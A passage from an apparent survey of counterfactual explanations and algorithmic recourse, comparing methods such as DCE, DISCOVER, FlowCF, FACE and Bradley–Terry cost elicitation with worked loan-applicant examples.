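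The published version, *Collective Counterfactual Explanations* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2025), no longer uses the band. It assumes that, in equilibrium, the number of people at each profile is proportional to the resources available there. The method minimises the applicants' average effort plus a penalty that grows as their new distribution departs from that of the people already accepted. The paper compares the method with six others on three real datasets and one artificial one, counting both the cost of the changes and a "cost of competition".

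The model of this competition is only as good as its assumption about resources. An accepted profile with few people in it may have room for only a few, or it may be a rare combination of features. The number of places is fixed for a scholarship or a job, but a lender that approves everyone above a threshold has no fixed number of places at any profile, so Maya and Jonas could both go to A.

Fairness between applicants can be another reason to restrict destinations. Valero-Leal and colleagues give another example, a group lawsuit in which a court may distrust compensation tailored to each plaintiff. They therefore compute one rule for the whole group, such as x′ = Ax + b, where A stretches or shrinks each feature and b shifts it. Limits on A keep the rule from pushing people far apart or collapsing them onto one point. The rule can also be applied to newcomers without a new search.

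The strictest rule of this type shifts everybody by the same amount, so if one applicant is £1,000 of income short and another £3,000, both have to be told to earn £3,000 more. Valero-Leal and colleagues allowed some stretching in their experiments and found that a common rule added a negligible amount to the transport cost for linear classifiers.

### Counterfactuals for a whole distribution

Some questions about a classifier or other model concern a group rather than one person. Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, consider a retailer whose model predicts each customer's spending from discounts and product recommendations. The retailer wants to know how the pattern of discounts and recommendations across customers would have to differ for predicted spending to follow a better pattern. Here the factual case and the counterfactual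 are both distributions of inputs.

The method, DCE for short, uses transport cost twice. To compare the model's outputs with the target, it sorts both lists, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If the predicted risks are 0.6 and 0.2 and the targets are 0.3 and 0.1, the result is (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.05. Inputs have many features and can't be sorted, so DCE uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects them onto many random directions, makes the same comparison along each one and averages the results.

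Both distances must stay below limits that the user sets, with a margin for sampling error. The search minimises (1 − η) · (input distance) + η · (output distance) and keeps adjusting η between 0 and 1, so that neither limit is met at the expense of the other. You (2025), presenting the same work, showed that the counterfactual distribution for 100 applicants from a German credit dataset lowered their average predicted risk from 31.3% to 17.5%. The distributions of age, loan amount and the other features remained similar.

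The input distance compares two populations without matching each person to their own counterfactual. Suppose one applicant earns £20,000 and another £40,000, and in the counterfactual they have swapped incomes. The two distributions are identical, so the transport cost is zero, although each applicant's income has changed by £20,000. This is harmless for the retailer, who cares about the overall pattern. But for applicants who want recourse, the distance can understate, though never overstate, how much they would have to change.

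Transport distance also ranks methods differently from a measure of individual effort. You et al. compared DCE with GLOBE-CE, Ley and colleagues' method, which moves a whole group in a common direction. They used a neural network trained on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit lines. Each method did better on the measure it was designed to minimise. The transport distance was 0.202 for DCE and 8.521 for GLOBE-CE. The measure of individual effort, which divides each feature into bins and counts moves between neighbouring bins, was 22.87 for DCE and 3.346 for GLOBE-CE.

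DCE needs gradients from the model it explains, and decision trees have none. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, keep DCE's two distances and replace the search. In each round, DISCOVER

1. divides the current total among the individual cases, so that each case has a score for its contribution;
2. selects the k cases with the highest scores and leaves all others as they are;
3. generates several altered versions of the dataset by editing only those k cases, mostly in directions that bring the inputs back towards the original distribution;
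4. keeps the version with the lowest total, or the current one if none is better.

The k cases can differ from round to round, so more than k people can end up with changes even though each round edits at most k. In one test on COMPAS, editing three cases at a time gave a steady improvement, while editing ten at a time led to large fluctuations and a worse result.

Categories have no meaningful direction to move in, so DISCOVER assigns each one a random point in an artificial space. It takes a step in that space and picks a category at random, with a higher probability for nearby ones. Which categories are neighbours is therefore random, but the final choice between versions still depends on the two distances.

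On models without gradients, DISCOVER came closest to the target outputs for COMPAS (0.141, against 0.238 for the next best method) and German Credit (0.229 against 0.361). Gu and colleagues state that it did so in every setting, but in their own figures GLOBE-CE came closer on HELOC, at 0.114 against DISCOVER's 0.160. GLOBE-CE moved the inputs much further, however, with an input distance of 6.663 against 0.051 for DISCOVER.

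### How FlowCF finds a counterfactual

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, also describe their method as transport from the refused class to the accepted class. It handles numerical and categorical features together and is designed to make small changes to few features.

FlowCF pairs each refused case with its ten nearest accepted cases, using L1 distance for numerical features and the number of mismatches for categorical ones. Any number of refused cases can share the same accepted neighbour. If each case had only one neighbour, Maya and Jonas would both be paired with A. This is transport with free destinations, and its cost is the sum of the individual distances.

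A neural network then learns the moves by flow matching. For each pair, training picks a random point on the straight line between the refused case x₀ and the accepted case x₁, and the network learns to predict the full displacement x₁ − x₀ from that point. For a category there is no line to follow, since nothing lies halfway between a temporary and a permanent contract. The network predicts a probability for each category at the destination instead. In the finished method, numbers move by a displacement and the most probable category replaces the old one. The loss for this step is

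(squared error of the displacement) + λ₁ · (error in the predicted categories) + λ₂ · (validity loss),

with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. The validity loss is positive while the altered case is still refused or only narrowly accepted, and 0 beyond a set margin, so it gives no reason to move further than that. To compute it without access to the inside of the classifier, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi train a second network to imitate the classifier's decisions.

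FlowCF produces a counterfactual in a single step from the refused case. The displacement that minimises squared error from there is the average of the displacements to the ten neighbours. If five of them earn £40,000 and five earn £60,000, the average displacement leads to an income of £50,000, which none of them earns. The validity loss can shift the result further, so the counterfactual need not match any real accepted case, even though every training pair ends at one.

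**Freezing features.** The network from the first step changes almost everything. A second network, the gate, therefore gives each feature j a value gⱼ between 0 and 1. At 0 the feature keeps its original value and at 1 it makes the full move. The gate's loss is

validity loss + 0.3 · Σ gⱼ + 0.375 · (Σ |gⱼvⱼ| + Σ gⱼpⱼ).

The first sum runs over all features and penalises every open gate. In the brackets, vⱼ is the displacement of a numerical feature and pⱼ is the predicted probability that a categorical feature will change. After training, FlowCF rounds each gⱼ to 0 or 1, and a feature whose gate is 0 keeps exactly its original value. This avoids having to minimise the number of changed features directly, which a gradient-based search can't do. Setting the gate for a feature such as age to 0 by hand guarantees that the feature never changes.

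In the last term, a category change with probability pⱼ = 1 adds 0.375 to the loss, exactly as much as one unit of numerical displacement. If the probability is 0.6, the change adds 0.6 times as much, or 0.225, even though the finished counterfactual will switch the category completely.

The third step holds the gate fixed and retrains the first network through it. The loss again contains the validity and distance terms, plus a small penalty for drifting from what the network learned in the first step. This retraining shortens the moves in the features that the gate leaves open.

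To explain a new case, FlowCF runs each of the two networks once and does not query the classifier. This makes it fast, with training and explaining 1,000 cases taking under 35 seconds per dataset, but it also means the method itself does not detect when a counterfactual fails.

### Adding up FlowCF's two kinds of change

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi tested FlowCF and six other methods on six datasets, with the same 1,000 refused cases for every method. Four datasets mix numbers and categories, and two, from astrophysics, contain only numbers. These are the averages over all six, where displacement is the mean change per numerical feature in standard deviations:

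| | FlowCF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical displacement | 0.226 | 0.763 (CCHVAE) |
| Numerical features changed | 29% | 89% (DiCE) |
| Categorical features changed | 39% | 15% (DiCE) |
| Validity | 0.939 | 1.000 (DiCE and DiCoFlex) |

FlowCF had the lowest numerical displacement and changed the fewest numerical features on every dataset. The paper presents both properties as making a counterfactual easy to understand and act on, but the evaluation included no users and no plausibility score.

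The size of FlowCF's advantage varies widely between datasets. Compared with the best other method on each dataset, its displacement was 93% lower on Adult and 91% lower on a bank-marketing dataset, but only 9% and 1% lower on the two datasets without categorical features. On one of these, MAGIC, its total displacement was 3.58 standard deviations and DiCE's was 3.63. FlowCF changed about two of the ten features by a large amount, while DiCE changed nearly all of them by a little. Whether the shorter list is better for the user depends on whether fewer changes matter more than smaller ones.

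FlowCF seems to keep some of its numerical changes small by changing categories instead. On Adult, it changed 49% of the categorical features, while DiCE changed 1%. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to look at numerical and categorical changes together.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report the two kinds separately. The following calculation, which is not theirs, multiplies each of their average scores by the number of features of that kind. Credit default, for example, has 14 numerical and 9 categorical features, so FlowCF's total displacement there is 14 × 0.050 = 0.70 standard deviations. The break-even is the exchange rate at which FlowCF and DiCE have the same total.

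| Dataset | FlowCF: standard deviations | FlowCF: category changes | DiCE: standard deviations | DiCE: category changes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Adult | 0.19 | 3.91 | 10.57 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Lending Club | 2.14 | 1.64 | 4.46 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| Bank marketing | 0.36 | 3.59 | 9.43 | 1.48 | 4.3 |

On Credit default, FlowCF moves numeric features 0.85 standard deviations less than DiCE but makes 0.91 more category changes. DiCE therefore has the lower transport cost when a category change counts for more than about 0.94 standard deviations. Its cost is very slightly lower with a 0/1 mismatch, which counts each change as 1, and clearly lower with L1 distance on one-hot columns, which counts each change as 2. On the other three datasets, FlowCF has the lower cost under both measures.

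Wachter and colleagues' original 2017 search is sometimes a stronger rival to FlowCF than DiCE is. As Panagiotou and Ntoutsi ran it, the search changes only numerical features, and on Adult it moved them by 3.1 standard deviations in total. That is less than FlowCF's total if a category change counts as more than about 0.75 standard deviations. If a category change counts as one standard deviation, FlowCF's total is 4.1. FlowCF's own loss uses this same rate if its inputs are scaled like its scores.

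These averages cover only valid counterfactuals, and the valid cases differ between methods. On Credit default, DiCE succeeded for all 1,000 people and FlowCF for 841. If the other 159 were the harder cases, leaving them out makes FlowCF look better than it is. But to cancel its numerical advantage, those 159 would need an average displacement of about 6 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for the 841.

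## The view that a counterfactual must resemble real cases

FlowCF can recommend an income that no accepted applicant earns, and none of the scores in its evaluation would penalize this. Many researchers think an evaluation should penalize it. They think a useful counterfactual describes a kind of person who exists, preferably one the bank has accepted before, even if that requires a larger change.

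### What can go wrong at the nearest point

The nearest point across the decision boundary may not describe any real person. De Oliveira and colleagues ran DiCE on a person in the Adult census data who worked 30 hours a week, and two of its four counterfactuals involved working 97 hours. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that classifiers tend to be less reliable in regions with few training cases. An applicant who changes her details to fall in such a region may get her loan and later default on it.

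A counterfactual may also change the decision only because of a quirk in the model. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a random forest that assigns one class to a small region deep inside the other class's region, though the small region contains no training cases. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified real case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. A point in the small region fails this test. To see how common such points are, they sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified real case of another class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Where these made up more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals, three existing search methods still returned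 justified ones 63% to 100% of the time.

A developer would want to know about the pocket because it is a fault in the model, but a physician who wants to know why a patient received a diagnosis learns nothing about medicine from it. However, justification is a weaker requirement than resemblance. Under logistic regression the accepted region is connected, so every counterfactual is justified, even one that involves a tenfold rise in income.

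The third danger is that the bank retrains its model. Models that are about equally accurate can still disagree about individuals, and they can disagree most where there are no data to constrain them. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared the nearest counterfactuals with the nearest ones that the data support, meaning those with a probability above zero under the true distribution of cases. The supported ones can never be nearer, since they come from a smaller set of candidates. In the experiments, they required larger changes under one fixed model but were more likely to remain valid when the model changed. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) reviews research from 2022 which found that staying close to the data may not be enough to keep a counterfactual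 valid.

### How the scores measure resemblance

The simplest score is the mean distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest training cases, usually those in the desired class:

(1/k) · Σ d(x′, xᵢ), summed over the k nearest cases xᵢ.

One measure of plausibility is the mean distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest neighbours in the target class. A low value means that similar people exist. The choice of k matters a great deal. Some researchers average over the whole class, which favours central positions even when they are empty. Suppose the accepted applicants form three equal groups at (0, 5), (5, 0) and (10, 5). With L1 distance, the mean distance to all the applicants is 6.67 from any of the groups, but only 5 from the point (5, 5), where there are no applicants.

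Estimated density replaces distances with a smooth bump around every training case:

p̂(x′) = (1/n) · Σ K(x′ − xᵢ), summed over all n cases,

where K is highest at zero and falls away with distance. It favours crowded places. The width of the bumps is a free choice, and wide ones can fill the gap between two groups.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the crowding around x′ with the crowding around its neighbours. Let r(o) be the distance from a case o to its own kth nearest neighbour. Then

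- reach(x′, o) = the larger of r(o) and d(x′, o);
- ρ(x′) = 1 / (average reach from x′ to its k nearest neighbours);
- LOF(x′) = (average ρ of those neighbours) / ρ(x′).

A LOF near 1 means the data are about as dense around x′ as around its neighbours, and higher values mean x′ is more isolated than they are. If a counterfactual is £3,000 from neighbours who are £1,000 apart, its LOF is about 3. If the neighbours are £3,000 apart, its LOF is about 1, so LOF penalises people in thinly populated regions less than plain density does. LOF also doesn't use class labels, so a counterfactual surrounded by refused applicants can still have a LOF near 1.

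A different approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a case and then tries to rebuild it. Having learned from real cases, it should rebuild similar ones accurately, so the reconstruction error ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² serves as a measure of strangeness. Van Looveren and Klaise's *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) uses two scores of this kind. With one autoencoder trained on the desired class, one on the original class and one on all the data, they are

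IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_desired(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE_desired(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁.

Lower scores are better on both measures. But because IM1 is a ratio, it can favour a case that neither network can rebuild well. Errors of 50 and 100 give a score of 0.5, which is better than the 0.8 given by errors of 4 and 5. This may be why *DA-DGCEx* (2021) found lower IM1 values for some counterfactual images that looked less realistic.

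The same 2019 work also measures the squared distance to a class prototype, ‖E(x′) − prototype‖², where E is the half of the autoencoder that compresses its input. The prototype is an average of the compressed versions of several nearby cases in the desired class. Typical members of the class therefore score better than unusual ones whom the bank would also accept.

The trust score brings the class labels back in. For a counterfactual it is

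(distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the desired class),

so above 1 the counterfactual is closer to accepted people than to refused ones. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested it on a network that had learned to read handwritten digits, by showing it pictures of clothing. The network was often about 99% sure that a shirt was an eight. Images that LOF marked as outliers had a mean trust score of 0.97, against 1.32 for the rest. But distances of 200 and 100 give the same ratio as 2 and 1, so a high trust score doesn't guarantee that anyone is near.

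Finally, a second classifier g, trained separately, can test the counterfactuals, and the score is the share for which g(x′) = y′. This penalises changes that exploit a quirk of one model, although both models can also assign y′ to an unrealistic combination of features. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs the original network many times with random parts switched off and takes the average and spread of its predictions.

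### Plausibility against proximity

Suppose an applicant is 25 points short of approval. Each extra £1,000 of income is worth 3 points and each extra £1,000 of savings is worth 4. The bank's records contain two accepted people like her, one with £8,000 more in savings and one with £9,000 more income. In thousands of pounds, with straight-line distances, four of her options are:

| Plan | Extra income | Extra savings | Distance from the applicant | Distance to the nearest accepted person |
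|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

A is the nearest counterfactual, but no real case resembles it. On a graph with the fourth column on the horizontal axis and the fifth on the vertical axis, A, B and C form the trade-off curve, where one score can improve only if the other gets worse. D is off the curve because C is just as plausible and nearer.

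The slope of the curve shows how much more she must change for each unit closer she gets to a real person. Going from A to B adds 2 to the change she must make and brings her 4 closer. Going from B to C adds 1 and brings her only 1 closer. A method that minimises the change plus μ times the distance to a real person will choose A if μ is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 1, and C if it is higher. So μ is another exchange rate that somebody has to set, and the curve doesn't show which value is right.

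Rejecting outlier counterfactuals can increase their average distance from the original cases, by an amount that varies between datasets. De Oliveira and colleagues compared P2CE, which rejects outliers during its search, with an older method that doesn't. P2CE identifies outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees in which unusual cases end up alone after few splits. For 50 people from the Adult data, rejecting outliers raised the average distance from 0.138 to 0.171 and lowered the share of outliers from 16% to 2%. On a German credit dataset, rejecting outliers made no difference because none of the nearest counterfactuals were outliers.

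### Routes through populated regions

C and D are equally plausible as destinations. But suppose the bank's records also include people with £2,000, £4,000, £6,000 and £8,000 more income than the applicant, and nobody with between £0 and £8,000 more in savings. Poyiadzi and colleagues would then prefer D, because the records include people all along the path to it.

Their method, FACE, links each real case to the others within a maximum step ε. It leaves out links that would require an impossible change, such as a different sex, and an applicant can have further links removed, for instance if she won't change jobs. In the main version, each remaining link costs

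−log p̂(midpoint) · (length of the link),

so a step through an empty region costs more than an equally long step through a crowded one. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route to an accepted case that also meets minimum levels of density and classifier confidence. If the density is 0.5 all along the road to D and 0.1 in the gap before C, the routes cost 9 × 0.69 = 6.2 and 8 × 2.30 = 18.4.

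The result can depend on the settings. If ε is below £2,000, the applicant has no route. In tests on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual under strict settings, a good one after relaxing them, and bad ones after relaxing them further.

Later methods modify the path or drop the graph. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also adds up negative log-likelihood along a path, weighting each segment by its length. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers a strict rule, which requires every point on a step to lie in a dense enough region, and a looser one, which requires only the average density to be high enough and so permits a short jump across an empty stretch. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that FACE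 is slow and can return only cases already in the dataset. Their method generates new cases with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the desired class.

A populated route is also weaker evidence than it looks. The people along the route to D may always have earned those incomes, so the records may not include anyone who moved from one income to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues left the comparison with real changes over time to future work.

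### Three meanings of "plausible"

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) argue that different researchers have used "plausibility" to mean three different properties: proximity to the original case, representativeness of the data, and prototypicality, or closeness to the most typical members of the desired class. A scrawled 3 that the classifier narrowly accepts as a 5 illustrates proximity, an ordinary handwritten 5 illustrates representativeness, and a textbook 5 illustrates prototypicality.

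They measured proximity with L1 and L2 distance. For prototypicality, they computed how training on the counterfactual and on a prototype would each change the network, then took the cosine of the angle between the two sets of changes. They scored representativeness in several ways, and even these scores disagreed. The table gives the results for 50 digits that a network had misclassified. Substitutability is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained only on the counterfactuals, as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on real prototypes. Higher is better for the version of LOF used here.

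| Method | Dropout average (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF (higher is better) | Substitutability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8 |

Revise, which searches in the compressed space of a generative model, scored best of the four methods on LOF and worst on both the dropout average and IM1. It also made larger changes than the other three. A paper that reported only LOF could present Revise as the most plausible method.

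Kareem, Bosman and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale in *Does Target Class Matter?*. They ran five methods on nine networks and two image datasets. Across nearly 23,000 counterfactual digits, the correlation between IM1 and average similarity to real images of the target class was 0.01. They added another score, Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values and low when an image is speckled or chequered. On the digits, Van Looveren and Klaise's method had the best average IM1 and the worst Moran's I. That method minimises an autoencoder's error during its search, which may give it an advantage on IM1 because IM1 is also calculated with autoencoders.

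Their main finding is that a method's success depends on which class the counterfactual is supposed to reach. Most evaluations pick one target class for each image, but Kareem and colleagues tried all nine. PIECE, a method designed for plausibility, reached at least one target for 79% of the digits but succeeded in only 27% of all attempts. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 7 into a 6 in 9%. These success rates were partly limited by a time allowance, and they don't measure how realistic the results look. They do show that a method can seem reliable because its evaluators chose easy targets. The problem is smaller for loan decisions, which have only one other class.

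### Changing the model instead of the search

All of these methods accept the classifier as it is and look for better counterfactuals. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the classifier, so that an ordinary search is more likely to end among real cases. During training they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for the current model and use them to correct it. The loss is

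(classification error) + λ₁ · (divergence) + λ₂ · (adversarial error) + λ₃ · (a penalty on extreme scores).

The divergence is the model's score for a generated counterfactual minus its score for a real member of the desired class. Training the model to reduce it lowers the first score and raises the second. These effects cancel out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases. The adversarial term takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when every change is still tiny, and trains the model to assign them their original class.

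Altmeyer and colleagues measured the result in two ways. One was the mean distance to the desired class. The other, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole groups:

(average similarity among counterfactuals) + (average similarity among real cases) − 2 · (average similarity between the two).

On three of four real tabular datasets, the mean distance fell by about 10% and the discrepancy by 25% to 63% compared with ordinary training. On the fourth, Adult, the mean distance barely changed, perhaps because the dataset's many categorical features left few valid counterfactuals to train on.

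The method removes low-cost but unrealistic counterfactuals, which leaves some people without any. Validity fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on credit-card default, though Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to recover some of this. The method can also make a model depend less on a feature such as age, by not penalising counterfactuals for being unrealistic in that feature. With age held fixed, the cost of a valid counterfactual then fell by 66% on one credit dataset but rose by 18% on another. A bank that adopts the method also changes some of its decisions, because the boundary moves and some applicants near it will end up on the other side.

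### Resemblance is not feasibility

A profile ten years younger than the applicant may closely resemble hundreds of accepted people and so do well on most of the scores above, but she could never reach it. Apart from IM1, which takes account of her original class, these scores ignore her current profile. A profile therefore gets the same density whether she could reach it within days or only after a decade of saving. Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of unchangeable features "essential" if a counterfactual is to be useful. FACE does take her starting point into account, but someone still has to specify which changes are impossible.

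A counterfactual that resembles no real case can also be easy to carry out. A woman who has just inherited £4,000 and been promised a £3,000 raise can easily carry out plan A, although the bank has never seen anyone like her. A plausibility requirement would rule out the one plan that suits her.

### People missing from the data

Past data may contain few people like those who most need recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model on data that included no one under 35, and young adults had to make much larger changes to be approved. A plausibility score computed from the same records would make this worse, because every accepted profile it could draw on belongs to someone 35 or older.

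Small groups are at a disadvantage even when the records include them. Suppose 950 accepted applicants are employees and 50 are self-employed, and both groups are equally spread out. The density around a typical self-employed person is then one nineteenth of that around a typical employee. De Oliveira and colleagues assume that 5% of cases are outliers. A density score with that cut-off could label all 50 self-employed people as outliers, and the counterfactual for a self-employed applicant could then include becoming an employee. Delaney and colleagues note a related weakness in methods that retrieve real cases, which can give poor explanations or none to people with few close neighbours in the other class.

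LOF reduces this disadvantage by comparing each person with her nearest neighbours, and a bank could also compute density separately for each group. Neither helps if the bank has refused almost everyone in a group, because the group then has hardly any accepted members for a counterfactual to resemble.

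## The view that cost depends on the person and on what causes what

Two applicants with identical profiles can differ greatly in how hard they find the same change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that data about applicants do not show how hard a change is. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, give the example of an algorithm that advises a loan applicant to cut monthly expenses. The applicant can't, because the expenses are medical bills for a recent illness, which the profile doesn't show.

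Researchers who accept the objection have tried to replace distance in two ways. One is to model how features affect each other, so that a change that follows from another is not counted separately. The other is to find out what each person considers hard.

### When one change causes another

The applicant in the previous section was 25 points short of approval. Each extra £1,000 of income was worth 3 points, and each extra £1,000 of savings was worth 4. If we measure distance by adding up the changes in pounds, her nearest counterfactual is £6,250 more in savings.

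Now suppose that she saves half of any increase in income. Each £1,000 raise then brings 3 points directly and 2 more through her savings, so a raise of £5,000 is enough. In thousands of pounds, her options are:

| Plan | Change in income | Change in savings | Distance between profiles | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Get a raise | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

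The raise moves her further from her current profile, but it takes less effort because her savings then grow without further action. A method that minimises distance would instead return the plan to save more.

Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed searching over actions instead of profiles:

minimise cost(A; x) over all actions A, subject to f(x′) = y′,

where x′ is now the profile that results once action A has had all its effects. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, use the same formulation and also require the action to be feasible and the resulting profile to be plausible.

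Working out x′ requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes and a background term for everything else. Suppose the equation for savings is

savings = 0.5 · income + u,

and the applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £12,000. The calculation has three steps.

1. Infer her background term from her present profile. Here u is −£3,000, perhaps because she supports a relative.
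2. Replace the equation for the feature she acts on. Her income is now £35,000, whatever used to determine it.
3. Recompute the other features with the same u. Her savings become £17,500 − £3,000 = £14,500, which is £2,500 more than before.

With more features, one feature can affect another through intermediate ones. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) collects the effects in a matrix G, so that an action a changes the features by Gᵀa. In the example, raising income by a₁ and adding a₂ directly to savings changes income by a₁ and savings by 0.5a₁ + a₂. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* points out that if no feature affects another, the action has to supply the whole difference between the two profiles. Ordinary distance assumes that features never affect one another.

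Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. Suppose the bank deducts 6 points from people who have just started a new job. Leaving aside the effect on her savings, an applicant who changes employer to earn £9,000 more gains 27 points from her income and loses 6, which leaves her 4 short. A search that treats income as an independent feature would omit the deduction and wrongly predict that she would get the loan.

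Budde and colleagues add that a counterfactual profile does not distinguish between what a person does and what happens as a result. A person's savings can rise because she sells possessions or earns more, and these are different tasks even if they raise her savings by the same amount.

All this depends on knowing the causal equations. If the applicant actually saves a fifth of a raise instead of half, £5,000 more income brings only 19 points and the bank refuses her again. Records of other applicants might show that people with higher incomes have more savings, but part of the reason could be that older people tend to have more of both. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that such recommendations rest on assumptions about how the data were generated. The causal version also still usually measures the cost of an action with one of the ordinary norms, so a £1,000 raise counts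 as much as £1,000 of extra savings, which may not be right for a particular applicant.

### Inferring costs from choices

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, argue that asking people directly for their costs doesn't work well, because few can say how many times easier it is to change their address than their income. Most can say which of the two is easier, however, and a statistical model can estimate the costs from many such answers.

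They use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each feature f a strength β_f, and the probability that a person picks f over g as the easier one to change is

P(f over g) = e^(β_f) / (e^(β_f) + e^(β_g)).

The odds of picking f over g are therefore e^(β_f − β_g) to 1. If someone prefers changing the loan amount to changing her job 9 times in 10, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap between the two strengths is ln 9, or about 2.2. If she picks each equally often, the gap is 0. Gaps add, so odds of 3 to 1 for the loan amount over income and 3 to 1 for income over education imply odds of 9 to 1 for the loan amount over education, even if nobody asked about that pair.

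Rawal and Lakkaraju define the cost of changing a feature as −β_f, where the strength β_f is higher for features that are easier to change. But the gap between two features' strengths measures how consistently a person picks one change over the other, not how much more effort the other takes. Someone who always picks the slightly easier of two changes would produce a very large gap, even though the two take nearly equal effort. If she picks the same feature ten times out of ten, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and only a prior on the strengths keeps the estimate finite.

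Rawal and Lakkaraju show that ranking the features is not enough for choosing between recourses that change several of them. Suppose e^β is 10 for the loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age. One recourse changes the loan amount and age, and the other changes address and income. Rawal and Lakkaraju average the Bradley–Terry probabilities over the four pairs that take one feature from each recourse, which gives 0.55 in favour of the first. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the average falls to 0.32, which favours the second recourse.

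Some questions about single features make little sense, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest asking people to compare whole recourses. If a person prefers a recourse with two features to one with three, the method records that each feature of the first beats each feature of the second. This gives six results, each with a weight of one sixth. Some of these results will be misleading, since the person may have chosen the first recourse for one of its features and despite the other. The hope is that such errors cancel out over many comparisons.

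In simulations with 20 features and no real participants, the method recovered the strengths that had generated the answers, even when each recourse changed up to six features. The simulated strengths lay between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap between two strengths meant a preference of only 73% to 27%. Rawal and Lakkaraju leave a general proof of the method to future work.

The method also does not account for the size of each change. A raise of £500 and a raise of £20,000 both count as "income", so a person who accepts the first and rejects the second appears undecided about income.

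### A constant that the choices leave open

The model's probabilities depend only on the gaps between strengths, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any probability. Comparisons of single features therefore can't completely determine the strengths. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank a language model's candidate solutions to a problem, adds a small penalty on the squares of the strengths. Among all the equivalent sets of strengths, the penalty picks the one that sums to zero. This choice doesn't affect a ranking, because the order is the same in every set.

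Costs are different because recourse methods add them up. Suppose an applicant's answers give a strength of 1 for the loan amount and −1 for the credit score, so the cost weights are −1 and 1. A negative weight would make a larger change cost less, so we have to add a constant to both. Recourse A raises her credit score by 0.2 of its range, and recourse B reduces the loan by 0.4 of its range. The cost of each recourse is the feature's adjusted weight times the size of the change.

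| Constant added | Weight of loan amount | Weight of credit score | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Both rows fit her answers equally well, yet B is cheaper in the first and A in the second. In general, if δⱼ is the size of the change in feature j and c is the constant,

Σ (wⱼ + c) · δⱼ = Σ wⱼδⱼ + c · Σ δⱼ.

The last sum is the unweighted distance, so the constant sets how much that distance contributes to the personal cost. With a large enough constant, the personal ranking becomes the same as the impersonal one. If a method ignores the sizes of changes and only adds one cost per changed feature, the constant is instead a penalty for each changed feature, and a larger constant favours recourses that change fewer features.

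Rawal and Lakkaraju do not discuss the constant. Their method of comparing recourses avoids the problem, because the average probability depends only on differences between strengths. But they also offer −β as a cost for other search algorithms. In their simulations every strength is positive, so every cost is negative, and an algorithm that minimised the sum of these costs would favour changing as many features as possible.

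A choice between whole recourses can determine the constant if the model accounts for the size of each change. In the example, A has the lower cost only when the constant is above 3, so an applicant's choice of A is evidence that her constant is above 3. Splitting her choice into separate comparisons between features discards this information.

### Costs that change along the way

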